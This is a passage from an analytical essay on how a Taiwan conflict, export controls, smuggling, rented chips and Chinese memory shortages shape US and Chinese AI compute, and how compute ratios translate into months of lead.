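| Six months without chips, then normal output | 71 | 87 | 94 |
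| 20 months without chips, then output as originally forecast | 42 | 37 | 72 |
| 20 months without chips, then output at its 2026 level | 42 | 22 | 14 |
| No new chips before 2030 | 42 | 18 | 8 |

If chip output returned to its pre-war level after 20 months, the world would still have only 14 per cent of the compute forecast for the end of 2029, compared with 8 per cent if no new chips were made at all. Fabs would be making 25 million H100-equivalents a year, rather than the forecast 300 million or so. For AI forecasts, whether "recovery" means returning to pre-war output or to forecast output therefore matters more than whether it takes 20 months or several years.

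TSMC's experience suggests that 20 months is too short to restore high-volume production. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that developing a new process, building capacity for it and reaching high-volume production now takes five to seven years. Rebuilding an existing process would skip most of the development, but building a fab and starting production can itself take more than 20 months. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. It completed the building for its second Arizona fab about two years before production is due to start.

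TSMC can build faster when it has to. It now builds or converts nine phases of fabs a year, up from an average of four, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, and it plans to open its newest Tainan fab within two years of announcing it. But TSMC is expanding in peacetime, with its Taiwanese engineers and suppliers available. After a war, Samsung, Intel and what remained of TSMC would compete for the same machines and might not have those engineers. Restoring pre-war volume therefore seems more likely to take four or five years than 20 months. It could take 15 years if most of the expertise is lost too, but that seems unlikely because fabs already operate in Arizona, South Korea and elsewhere.

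A war over Taiwan would leave both sides with less compute than they would otherwise have, but China might lose less than America. Suppose America has 70 units of compute and China has 10, and both would normally double their stock every year. The war stops all Taiwanese production for two years, and America gets no new chips from anywhere else. Without the war, China would have added 30 units in that time. If its own fabs still supply a third of those, it ends up with 20 units, and America's advantage falls from sevenfold to 3.5-fold. If they supply only a tenth, China ends up with 13 units and the advantage falls to 5.4-fold.

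The result therefore depends on how many chips China can make at home and how quickly America can expand its own production. The essay on Taiwan war timelines does not settle which side would have the advantage, because America would still have its Arizona fab and Intel, and would probably stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. It also covers a war in which each country disables the other's fabs. Neither would then get new chips, and America might benefit from its larger existing stock.

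### China in control of working fabs

If China captured the fabs intact, America would lose Taiwanese chips for as long as China held the island. China would gain them only if it could keep the fabs running. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* argues that China couldn't, because the fabs need continued access to technology and equipment from the US and its allies. TSMC's expertise also depends heavily on its engineers, many of whom would probably leave or refuse to cooperate.

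If China could run the captured fabs at even a tenth of the output that Dean expects in 2027, and turn all the dies into finished accelerators, it would more than double its compute in a year. America, meanwhile, would get almost no new compute. A tenth of that output is 6 million H100-equivalents, and China would have about 5 million at the end of 2026 if it held 12 per cent of the world compute in Dean's forecast, as the AI Futures Project guesses.

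But accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, and the three main suppliers are South Korean and American companies that would face heavy pressure not to sell it to China. So capturing the fabs would probably harm American supply much more than it helped Chinese supply, at least for the first few years. Later, China might learn from the machines and any engineers who stayed, which would help its own chip industry catch up.

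This also makes the fabs a poor reason for an invasion. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than its interest in AI. Chinese regulators are also considering a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having their advanced chips made abroad, including by TSMC. A government that wanted Taiwan mainly for its chips would have less reason to cut its own companies off from those chips.

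### A settlement that trades chip access

China might also blockade Taiwan or seize some outlying islands, then offer to back down in return for concessions. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that America might loosen its export controls or even let China use technology from TSMC or ASML, especially if American leaders did not yet think advanced AI was important.

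A deal like this wouldn't reduce the world's chip supply, so it might not delay AI, but it would reduce America's advantage. Suppose again that America has 70 units of compute and China has 10, and that this year's factories will add 70 and 10. The deal gives China 10 of America's new units. At the end of the year, America has 130 units and China has 30, so America's advantage is 4.3-fold instead of sevenfold. Moving an eighth of one year's output to China therefore reduces the advantage about as much as the two-year war in the earlier example.

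If the agreement only let China buy chips, the loss would end when the agreement did. Access to ASML's machines would have a more lasting effect, because China could keep making chips with them after relations broke down again.

The US government already treats both chips and Taiwan's security as negotiable to some extent. It collects a 25 per cent tariff on the H200 chips it allows China to buy, and Shalev reports that Trump had $11 billion of weapons for Taiwan on hold when he met Xi Jinping in May. Forecasters therefore have less reason to assume that chip controls would survive a crisis, though this isn't evidence that Trump would trade away access to TSMC.

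### Could the war come first?

Many AI forecasts that mention a war over Taiwan assume that the race itself causes it. In *AI 2027*, for example, China considers an invasion or blockade because America has so much more compute. The essay on Taiwan war timelines argues that war could easily come earlier and for other reasons. China is expanding its military, building barges suited to an invasion and holding more frequent exercises around the island, and 2027 is sometimes given as the year by which its forces hope to be ready. Xi may also want to take Taiwan in his lifetime, or before slower growth and an ageing population weaken China. The essay says forecasters can reasonably leave such a war out, but should state that they have done so and preferably estimate its likelihood.

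When the essay appeared, users of Manifold, a forecasting site, gave an invasion about a 22 per cent chance by the end of 2027 and a 37 per cent chance before 2030. These odds probably exclude blockades, so the chance of some kind of disruption would be higher. But the essay's author thought 22 per cent was perhaps a bit high and had bet against it.

The first of these probabilities should now be lower, because 2026 has almost passed without an invasion. If both estimates applied at the start of the year and the risk is spread evenly within each period, they imply about a 12 per cent chance of invasion in 2027 and 29 per cent before 2030. These figures adjust only for elapsed time, not for events in 2026 such as Xi's warning in May that mishandling Taiwan could lead to conflict.

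The main objection is that advanced AI may arrive too soon for a war to matter. According to the essay itself, anyone confident that we will be well on the way to superintelligence before 2030 should give its argument less weight. The objection is stronger now because some of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, whose median dates for superintelligence were in the 2030s at the time of the essay, now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. At the adjusted odds, the chance of an invasion before mid-2027 is only about 6 per cent, and most of the chips for research in those months are already installed. But a forecaster who expects the same milestone in 2030 has to consider a risk almost five times as large, and an invasion could mean several years of missing chips.

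An example shows what a forecast loses by ignoring the war. Suppose a milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time between the start of 2027 and the start of 2035, so the median is the start of 2031. Now add a 20 per cent chance of a war that delays it by three years, which is within the range of the simulated delays from lost production. The median moves by

0.2 × 3 = 0.6 years

or about seven months. The chance that the milestone arrives after the start of 2035 was zero. Now it is the chance of a war times the chance that the original date was in the last three of the eight years:

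0.2 × 3 ÷ 8 = 0.075

or 7.5 per cent.

This example slightly overstates the change in the median, because it lets the war delay milestones that AI would have reached before the war began. If the war can only start at the beginning of 2030, arrival dates before then stay the same and the median moves by three months. The chance of arrival after the start of 2035 is still 7.5 per cent.

### The Iran war as a test

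The chip industry suffered a supply shock in 2026, when the American and Israeli war with Iran, which began in late February, closed the Strait of Hormuz to most ships. The closure cut off about 20 per cent of the world's liquefied natural gas, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by around 70 per cent. It also blocked helium exports from Qatar. Chipmakers need helium to cool wafers and keep out reactive gases, and the Persian Gulf normally supplies about a third of the world's helium.

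In April, shortly after a ceasefire, Epoch AI predicted that even many more months of closure probably wouldn't stop AI chip production. TSMC spent less than 3 per cent of its 2024 revenue on electricity, so power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten its fabs. Chipmakers could also outbid most other helium users, and South Korea said its reserves would last through June.

Epoch AI was more concerned about data centres and investment. Iran had hit Amazon and Oracle data centres in the Gulf and threatened the large Stargate site that OpenAI plans to use in the United Arab Emirates. Higher electricity costs could also make investors cancel planned data centres in Europe and Asia. The most important direct effect might be that lost oil exports would leave Gulf investors, who had reportedly invested or pledged a total of about $300 billion in AI, with less to invest. But they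 were investing tens of billions of dollars a year in an industry that might soon spend more than a trillion a year.

The prediction about chip production has held up. TSMC's revenue rose by 12 per cent in the second quarter and 16 per cent in the third, and its third-quarter profit was a record, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). Its profit margin fell that quarter, which TSMC blamed on the cost of starting 2nm production. In October, it raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth from just over 40 per cent to about 44 per cent. These results don't show how Gulf investment fared, or whether less profitable companies went without helium so that chipmakers could have it.

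TSMC got through the shock because it could afford to pay more for gas and helium, and because other countries had some to sell. America produces about a third of the world's helium and is the largest exporter of liquefied natural gas. In a blockade, TSMC would still have the money, but ships might be unable to reach Taiwan. If the fabs were destroyed, almost nobody else could make 3nm wafers for Nvidia at any price.

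## How much computing power China can make, buy or rent

Chinese organisations can buy AI chips from Chinese designers, import foreign chips legally, smuggle them in, or rent them in data centres abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that these four sources totalled 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 14 per cent of the world's stock. The 90 per cent range is 1.8 to 4.8 million.

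Nobody has published a similar count for the end of 2026, but later evidence allows a rough update.

| Source of compute (millions of H100-equivalents) | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from Chinese designers | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Legal imports | 0.46 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 to 0.66 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.0 | 1.0 to 2.3 |
| Total | 2.8 to 3.0 | 4.2 to 6.1 |

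The figure for Chinese designers adds 1.1 million H100-equivalents for 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest of them, will make 880,000 this year, and assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of Chinese output. The high figure for smuggling is based on the same volume as in 2025, and the high figure for rental is based on growth in line with the world's stock. The low figures are based on almost no growth in either.

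If the world's stock of chips reaches 45 million, as recent sales growth implies, China will have 9 to 14 per cent of it. The share inside China will fall to 7 to 8 per cent, from 9 or 10 per cent a year earlier, because the rest of the world is adding chips faster. The uncertainty is much wider than these ranges, especially for smuggled and rented chips.

Two weak cross-checks support the 2025 total. A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need for their known training and services, and also got 2.8 million, but its author admits to a lot of guesswork. A reader of the first article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations, which is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China, but only about 800,000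 if it refers to 8-bit operations.

### Export rules and import rules

The United States has restricted exports of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia kept selling there by designing weaker versions. The last of these, the H20, has about 15 per cent of an H100's processing performance, so the 1.5 million H20s that Chinese customers bought count as 224,000 H100-equivalents. That figure understates their value for running trained models, because the H20 has high memory bandwidth. The US government blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, but by then Chinese regulators were discouraging imports of the chip.

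In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to China. According to the news site Forkast, American officials now decide case by case whether to approve exports of chips below two limits. The first is a total processing performance of 21,000, measured as trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second is a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, with a processing performance of about 15,800, but Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, is about 2.5 times as powerful and does not. Exporters also have to accept shipment caps and let an independent laboratory review the chips.

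Few H200s have reached China so far. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to approve sales faster, so American reluctance doesn't seem to be the main reason so few have arrived.

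China requires its own import licences. ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Each company's American licence probably covers up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Those chips would have to go to Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them. If both companies eventually used their full allowances, China would gain 200,000 H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of what Huawei makes in a year.

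China is short of chips, yet it has turned away American ones. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought in December 2025 that China was refusing the H20 to get permission for something better (McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*). That explanation looks weaker now, because the United States has since offered better chips and China has let in very few. Chinese officials could be holding out for Blackwell chips, but they may just want to guarantee customers for Chinese chip designers. The American think tank IFP expects China to protect demand for domestic chips whatever the United States allows. It argues that imports would add to China's compute without replacing domestic chips, because Chinese factories can't meet demand.

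Large imports would increase China's computing power faster than its own factories could. McGuire calculated that importing 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. IFP estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if it exported no chips to China and nobody smuggled any. Washington has not approved sales of the B30A, a Blackwell chip designed for China, but IFP estimated that they would reduce the US advantage to less than fourfold.

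### Smuggled and rented chips

Estimates of smuggling have to start from publicly reported cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists indictments and news investigations that together allege almost 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Half of these come from one case, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting equipment worth $2.5 billion.

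Epoch AI estimates the total from known cases by guessing that authorities and journalists detect between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling, and by allowing for false allegations. This gives a median of 530,000. A separate calculation multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by the volume each handles, and gives 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

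ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is lower mainly because ChinaTalk assumes smugglers brought in fewer of the powerful Blackwell chips. News of a single case, Supermicro, led ChinaTalk to raise its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

Trade records provide some independent evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the roughly $3 billion difference would buy about 170,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggling on that scale through one country makes the lowest estimates less likely.

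US rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips in foreign data centres, as long as the companies aren't on a sanctions list and don't use the chips for forbidden purposes. Most of the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate are in Southeast Asia, including at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, where ByteDance uses Oracle's chips. Part of the estimate is a guess, because it includes a multiplier for data centres that nobody has found yet.

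*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. American cloud companies own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and the upper estimate is roughly what remains after subtracting the share that American AI labs use. Chinese companies almost certainly rent far less than that, since the cloud companies have many other customers. But the cloud companies don't publish figures on their Chinese customers, so outsiders can't rule out a total several times as large as ChinaTalk's.

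Chinese developers could also lose access to rented chips more easily than to owned ones, because the US government could ban renting and cut them off at once. ChinaTalk doubts that they can use rented chips for large training runs, because the data centres are so far away. A reader objected that distance hardly matters for training and that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. The objection is convincing, because a training run doesn't have to respond to users in real time.

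### What limits a Chinese chip factory

Many Chinese chips have depended on foreign parts. Huawei used a shell company to get TSMC to make nearly 3 million dies in 2023 and 2024. The memory in Huawei's main 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, came from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei increasingly relies on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and on Chinese memory.

A simple formula shows how these inputs determine a year's output:

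output = p × min(W × n, M ÷ m)

where W is the number of wafers, n is the number of working chips that each wafer yields, M is the amount of usable memory, m is the memory in each chip, and p is a chip's performance in H100-equivalents. As with world supply, the scarcer input sets the limit.

SMIC's main handicap is that it can't buy EUV machines, so it uses older lithography machines and exposes the same layer several times to draw finer patterns. This takes longer, costs more and creates more chances for error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should fit only about 20 per cent more than its current one.

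Errors limit n, especially for large dies. If defects fall randomly on a wafer, the fraction of dies without one is

yield = e<sup>−D × a</sup>

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and a is the die's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm<sup>2</sup> phone chip with a yield of 70 per cent. The same density of defects would ruin 88 per cent of dies with an area of 800 mm<sup>2</sup>.

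Defects probably explain why Huawei made the dies smaller in its newer chip. The 910C has two dies of about 665 mm<sup>2</sup> each, while its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm<sup>2</sup>. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, and ignoring waste at the edges, a wafer would yield enough good dies for about 9 of the older chips or 31 of the newer ones. Huawei can accept a somewhat weaker chip if it gets three times as many from each wafer. McGuire saw the 950's lower performance as a sign that SMIC was struggling, which may also be true.

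The next table uses invented figures. A factory has 50,000 wafers a year, gets 30 chips from each, and has 48 million gigabytes of memory. Each chip needs 96 gigabytes and performs half as well as an H100.

| Change | Chips the wafers allow | Chips the memory allows | Output (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 million | 0.5 million | 250,000 |
| Twice as many wafers | 3 million | 0.5 million | 250,000 |
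| Twice as many working chips per wafer | 3 million | 0.5 million | 250,000 |
| Twice the performance per chip | 1.5 million | 0.5 million | 500,000 |
| Twice as much memory | 1.5 million | 1 million | 500,000 |
| Four times as much memory | 1.5 million | 2 million | 750,000 |
| Twice the performance and twice the memory per chip | 1.5 million | 0.25 million | 250,000 |

While memory is the limiting input, output equals M × p ÷ m, the total memory multiplied by the performance the designer gets from each gigabyte. Better yields and extra wafers therefore don't raise output, and a better chip may not either if it needs proportionally more memory. With four times as much memory, wafers run out first, and SMIC's yields affect output again.

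### Where Huawei gets its memory

The United States banned sales of HBM to China in December 2024. Chinese companies had rushed to buy about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each before the ban took effect, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026, and estimates that little of Huawei's production this year depends on Chinese-made HBM.

| Chip | Memory | Chips made in 2026 |
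|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of the 1.5 million total is the 950PR, which doesn't need HBM, so the total doesn't necessarily contradict what Forkast reports, that Huawei may struggle to make even 1 million Ascend chips this year without more foreign HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing the user's request, the stage of running a model when slow memory does the least harm.

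The estimate for Chinese HBM may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported at the end of November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without saying who made it. The supplier could be CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer. If Huawei couldn't make any of the 240,000 chips that need Chinese HBM, its output would fall by about 120,000 H100-equivalents, or 14 per cent.

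Supply should grow quickly from this low level. Epoch AI cites forecasts that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Other Chinese designers will compete for this memory, so Epoch AI expects Huawei's share to drop from 75 to 65 per cent. Chips are finished about five months after work on their memory begins, so most of the capacity CXMT adds in 2026 will supply chips finished in 2027.

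### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

McGuire compared Huawei's total computing output with Nvidia's, assuming volumes for Huawei that he considered very aggressive: 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei's output still came to only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. With half as many chips, which he thought more realistic, it would be less than 3 per cent in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2027.

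Huawei has done better than McGuire's realistic case. Epoch AI now estimates that it made 800,000 chips in 2025, the number McGuire called aggressive, and will make 1.5 million in 2026. But those 1.5 million chips will have less than 4 per cent of the computing power of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will make, or at most 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. McGuire underestimated how many chips Huawei would make but was not far wrong about its share of computing power, because Nvidia's chips are so much more powerful.

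Huawei's share could fall once the stockpile is gone. Using only Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI divides the gap into a difference in memory supply and a difference in performance per gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

The 2026 gap in memory supply is larger than the gap in actual output because it leaves out stockpiled, smuggled and slower memory. CXMT's expansion will reduce Nvidia's advantage in memory supply from 73-fold to 11-fold by 2028. But Nvidia's newer chips will get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, so the gap in output will narrow much less than the gap in memory. The forecast for Nvidia is uncertain too, since it may change how much memory its 2028 chip has. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output would be 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028.

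More HBM, whether smuggled or made in China, would help Huawei but not bring it close to Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese factories that year, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still make only 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia. In an optimistic case for 2030, in which China makes 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia should make several times that many as early as 2028.

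### Signs of faster progress

In September 2026, Huawei announced that its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, would arrive in the first quarter of 2027 (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). That is three quarters earlier than planned (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). Each new generation should double the performance of the one before. Huawei also said it had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems that link many chips so they work together.

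An earlier launch date raises p sooner but doesn't increase the supply of memory. If the 960DT has the same amount of memory as the 950DT, the same HBM supply could yield up to twice as much compute, but if the new chip has twice as much memory, Huawei's total compute output won't change while HBM is the limit. Huawei admitted at the same event that it couldn't keep up with demand, and it recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent because components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in one data centre, half of Epoch AI's estimate for the year's production.

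Huawei's strongest argument is that large systems can make up for weak chips. The company plans to link 8,192 chips in a single system, while Nvidia links 72 in its standard rack. A Morgan Stanley analyst quoted by The Straits Times thinks this kind of design is narrowing the effective gap. But the 8,192 chips can't all communicate at full speed at once, and Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how much this reduces performance. Linking chips also doesn't increase the number available.

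Software probably makes the real gap larger than it is on paper. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers but had to go back to Nvidia. Chinese labs still do most of their training on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones to run the finished models. This could change as more developers use Huawei's software and find its faults.

### A large share of a small market

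Chinese chips look much more successful in market statistics. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that TrendForce expects domestic suppliers to take 56 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026, and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves another 23 per cent. The foreign share would fall from 34 to 21 per cent. For high-end AI chips alone, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) puts the domestic share at nearly 90 per cent.

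Chinese designers can have a large share of their home market but a tiny share of world output, because import limits shrink the home market. Suppose they supply 1.1 million H100-equivalents in a year, Chinese customers import another 300,000, and the whole world makes 25 million. Chinese designers then have 79 per cent of their home market and 4.4 per cent of world output. If regulators cut imports to 100,000, the home share rises to 92 per cent even though Chinese designers supply no more chips. China gets less compute overall, and its share of the world's new compute falls from 5.6 to 4.8 per cent.

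Market shares also depend on what analysts count. SemiWiki's *Beijing pushes domestic chips over foreign tech to cut dependence* cites data showing that Nvidia sold 55 per cent of the AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, well above TrendForce's 34 per cent for all foreign suppliers. A growing domestic share is good evidence that Huawei and its rivals will have customers and money for expansion, but weak evidence of how many chips they can make.

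### When China could do without foreign equipment

For SMIC to match TSMC's density with ordinary chips, China would need its own EUV machines, which Epoch AI thinks it probably won't have until after 2030. Even TSMC takes five to seven years to bring a new process to high-volume production. If China had a usable machine in 2031 and SMIC took that long, high-volume production would start between 2036 and 2038. If SMIC developed the process while engineers were still finishing the machine, and then needed only two or three more years, it could start in 2033 or 2034. Whether a forecast puts Chinese independence in the early or late 2030s therefore depends partly on whether "independence" means a first machine or a large supply of chips.

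Even if China had its own EUV machine, it could still need foreign equipment for other chipmaking steps. The American equipment makers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA each earned more than 30 per cent of their revenue from China in fiscal 2025, according to KrASIA, and Chinese companies buy many American tools through Southeast Asia. These purchases also help Chinese fabs expand now, so a fab can increase output for years while still depending on foreign tools.

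Huawei hopes to get around the lithography problem by stacking layers of logic, a method it calls LogicFolding. It says this will give its chips the transistor density of a process several generations ahead of SMIC's by 2031. China can still import most of the machines that bond the layers, and its packaging companies have long experience.

Yield is the main difficulty, because a stacked chip works only if both layers do. In Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacks would work if each layer were the size of a phone chip, but only about 1 per cent if each were 800 mm<sup>2</sup>. Huawei is starting with phone chips and doesn't plan a stacked Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia expects to stack much denser layers in 2028.

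### Why estimates of China's share differ

Published estimates of China's share of world compute range from 5 to 15 per cent. *AI 2027* gives China about 12 per cent, and the AI Futures Project uses 15 per cent in its later post *Why America Wins*. *Europe 2031* starts at about 11 per cent and assumes 15 per cent by 2031. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025.

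Estimates of China's current share of computing power differ mostly because they count different chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 5 per cent includes only Huawei's chips and legally imported ones. Adding chips from other Chinese designers (about 1 percentage point), smuggled chips (about 3) and rented chips (about 5) brings the total to 14 per cent, the same as ChinaTalk's estimate. In a newer Epoch AI estimate based on customs records, China's share of the compute sold since 2022 is about 10 per cent, close to the total of about 9 per cent without rented chips.

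*Europe 2031* also arrives at 11 per cent, but it measures the chips' electrical power. In H100-equivalents, it puts China's share at about 5 per cent. This implies that China's chips use about 2.5 times as much electricity for the same processing performance. If that difference persisted, China's 15 per cent share of power in 2031 would be only about 7 per cent of H100-equivalents. Power is a reasonable unit for planning electricity grids, but processing performance is the more useful measure for forecasting training runs.

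Forecasts for later years depend mainly on memory and imports. If Nvidia makes 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, China would have to add about 18 million to reach 15 per cent of the combined total. Huawei could make about 1 million with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Even if other Chinese designers made another 1 million, China would have to import, smuggle or rent the remaining 16 million. A forecaster who expects China's share of processing performance to reach 15 per cent before 2030 is therefore assuming either that the United States and China will both allow large imports, or that Chinese memory production will grow far faster than CXMT's plans suggest.

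## How compute shares translate into a lead

The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 per cent. Despite this fivefold American advantage, China stays only three to six months behind through 2028 in the group's scenario. American chips belong to many competing companies, and each developer trains its own models.

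### One project against another

In 2025, Google probably had more compute than any other American company, but it had only about 15 per cent of the world total and used some of that for other work. OpenAI had 5 to 10 per cent, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had barely 1 per cent. China could therefore make its best project much stronger by giving the chips it already has to one developer.

In *AI 2027*, China starts pooling chips in 2026, and its national project ends up with 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, out of the country's total of 15 per cent. The leading American company grows to between 15 and 20 per cent, so it has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as its Chinese rival. The scenario assumes that Washington enforces its export controls poorly, that China pools most of its chips by 2027, and that American companies hardly pool theirs at all. The AI Futures Project considers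 these assumptions generous to China.

By August 2026, the forecasters had seen no sign of the predicted pooling. China may also have less to pool than they assumed, since chips inside the country will make up only 7 or 8 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2026. A national project that got two thirds of those, as in the scenario, would have about 5 per cent of the world's stock. An American leader with 15 to 20 per cent would have three to four times as much.

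### From a ratio to months

Suppose the leader has r times as much effective compute as the follower, and both increase theirs g-fold a year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after t years, when

g<sup>t</sup> = r

Taking logarithms gives

lead in months = 12 × ln r ÷ ln g

Dean expected the world's stock of compute to grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it to grow 1.5-fold, so the company's compute would grow 3.4-fold. If algorithmic efficiency also improves 6-fold a year, the company's effective compute grows about 20-fold. At that rate, having five times a rival's compute equals a lead of 6.4 months (12 × ln 5 ÷ ln 20), and having twice as much equals a lead of 2.8 months.

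The table shows the lead at other growth rates. The slowest case uses the earlier example in which compute and efficiency slow down together.

| Yearly growth of effective compute | 1.5 times the compute | 2 times | 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3-fold (compute 1.8, efficiency 2.4) | 3.3 months | 5.7 months | 13.2 months |
| 10-fold (compute 3.4, efficiency 3) | 2.1 months | 3.6 months | 8.3 months |
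| 20-fold (compute 3.4, efficiency 6) | 1.6 months | 2.8 months | 6.4 months |
| 34-fold (compute 3.4, efficiency 10) | 1.4 months | 2.4 months | 5.5 months |

Faster algorithmic progress shortens the lead in time because the follower needs less time to multiply its effective compute by any given factor. It doesn't narrow the gap in ability. A leader with five times the compute has five times the effective compute at every moment, whether the follower needs 13 months or 5 to reach the leader's current level.

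At 20-fold annual growth, a compute advantage of 1.5 to 2 times gives a lead of only 1.6 to 2.8 months, less than the three to six months in the scenario. Compute alone therefore doesn't account for the predicted lag.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms. If Chinese developers instead adopt each improvement six months after the Americans, and efficiency improves 6-fold a year, their algorithms are always about 2.4 times less efficient. Combined with a twofold difference in compute, this gives a 4.9-fold difference in effective compute, or an American lead of 6.3 months. Adoption delays of one to five months would put the lead inside the scenario's range.

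The formula also assumes that both sides use their chips the same way. A national project with no customers could use all its chips for research. If the American leader had twice as many chips but used half of them to serve users, the two would have equal research compute, and the formula would give no lead.

Pooling would also take time to have its full effect. A government could reassign chips in a month, but the new project would still have to train models and run experiments. The formula gives the lag that the two sides would approach if the new ratio lasted, so it could be wrong for the first year or so.

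The assumption of equal growth rates matters most if AI starts to speed up AI research, because the leader gets the better AI first and so speeds up first. Suppose the leader is five times ahead and doubles its pace, from 20-fold a year to 400-fold, while the follower continues at 20-fold. After six months, the leader has gained a factor of 20 and the follower a factor of 4.5, so the lead has grown from 5-fold to 22-fold. At its own pace, the follower would need about a year to close that gap, up from about six months at the start. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled gives this scenario some empirical support.

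Theft can also change the lead suddenly, since a country that steals a finished model gets its abilities without having to train it. The country would still need chips to run the model and develop the next one.

### How algorithms reach the follower

The AI Futures Project expects no large difference in algorithms between the two countries, because ideas spread from company to company. Developers learn from published papers, from the documents companies release with their models, and from using the models themselves. Companies hire researchers away from competitors and ask them what they know. Some secrets are stolen. The group thinks this explains why all the big companies in both countries are within about a year of one another. Governments could tighten security, but if they isolated researchers on a military base and took away their phones, many would quit.

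Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, spread ideas both ways between the US and China. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, and *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers have built products on them.

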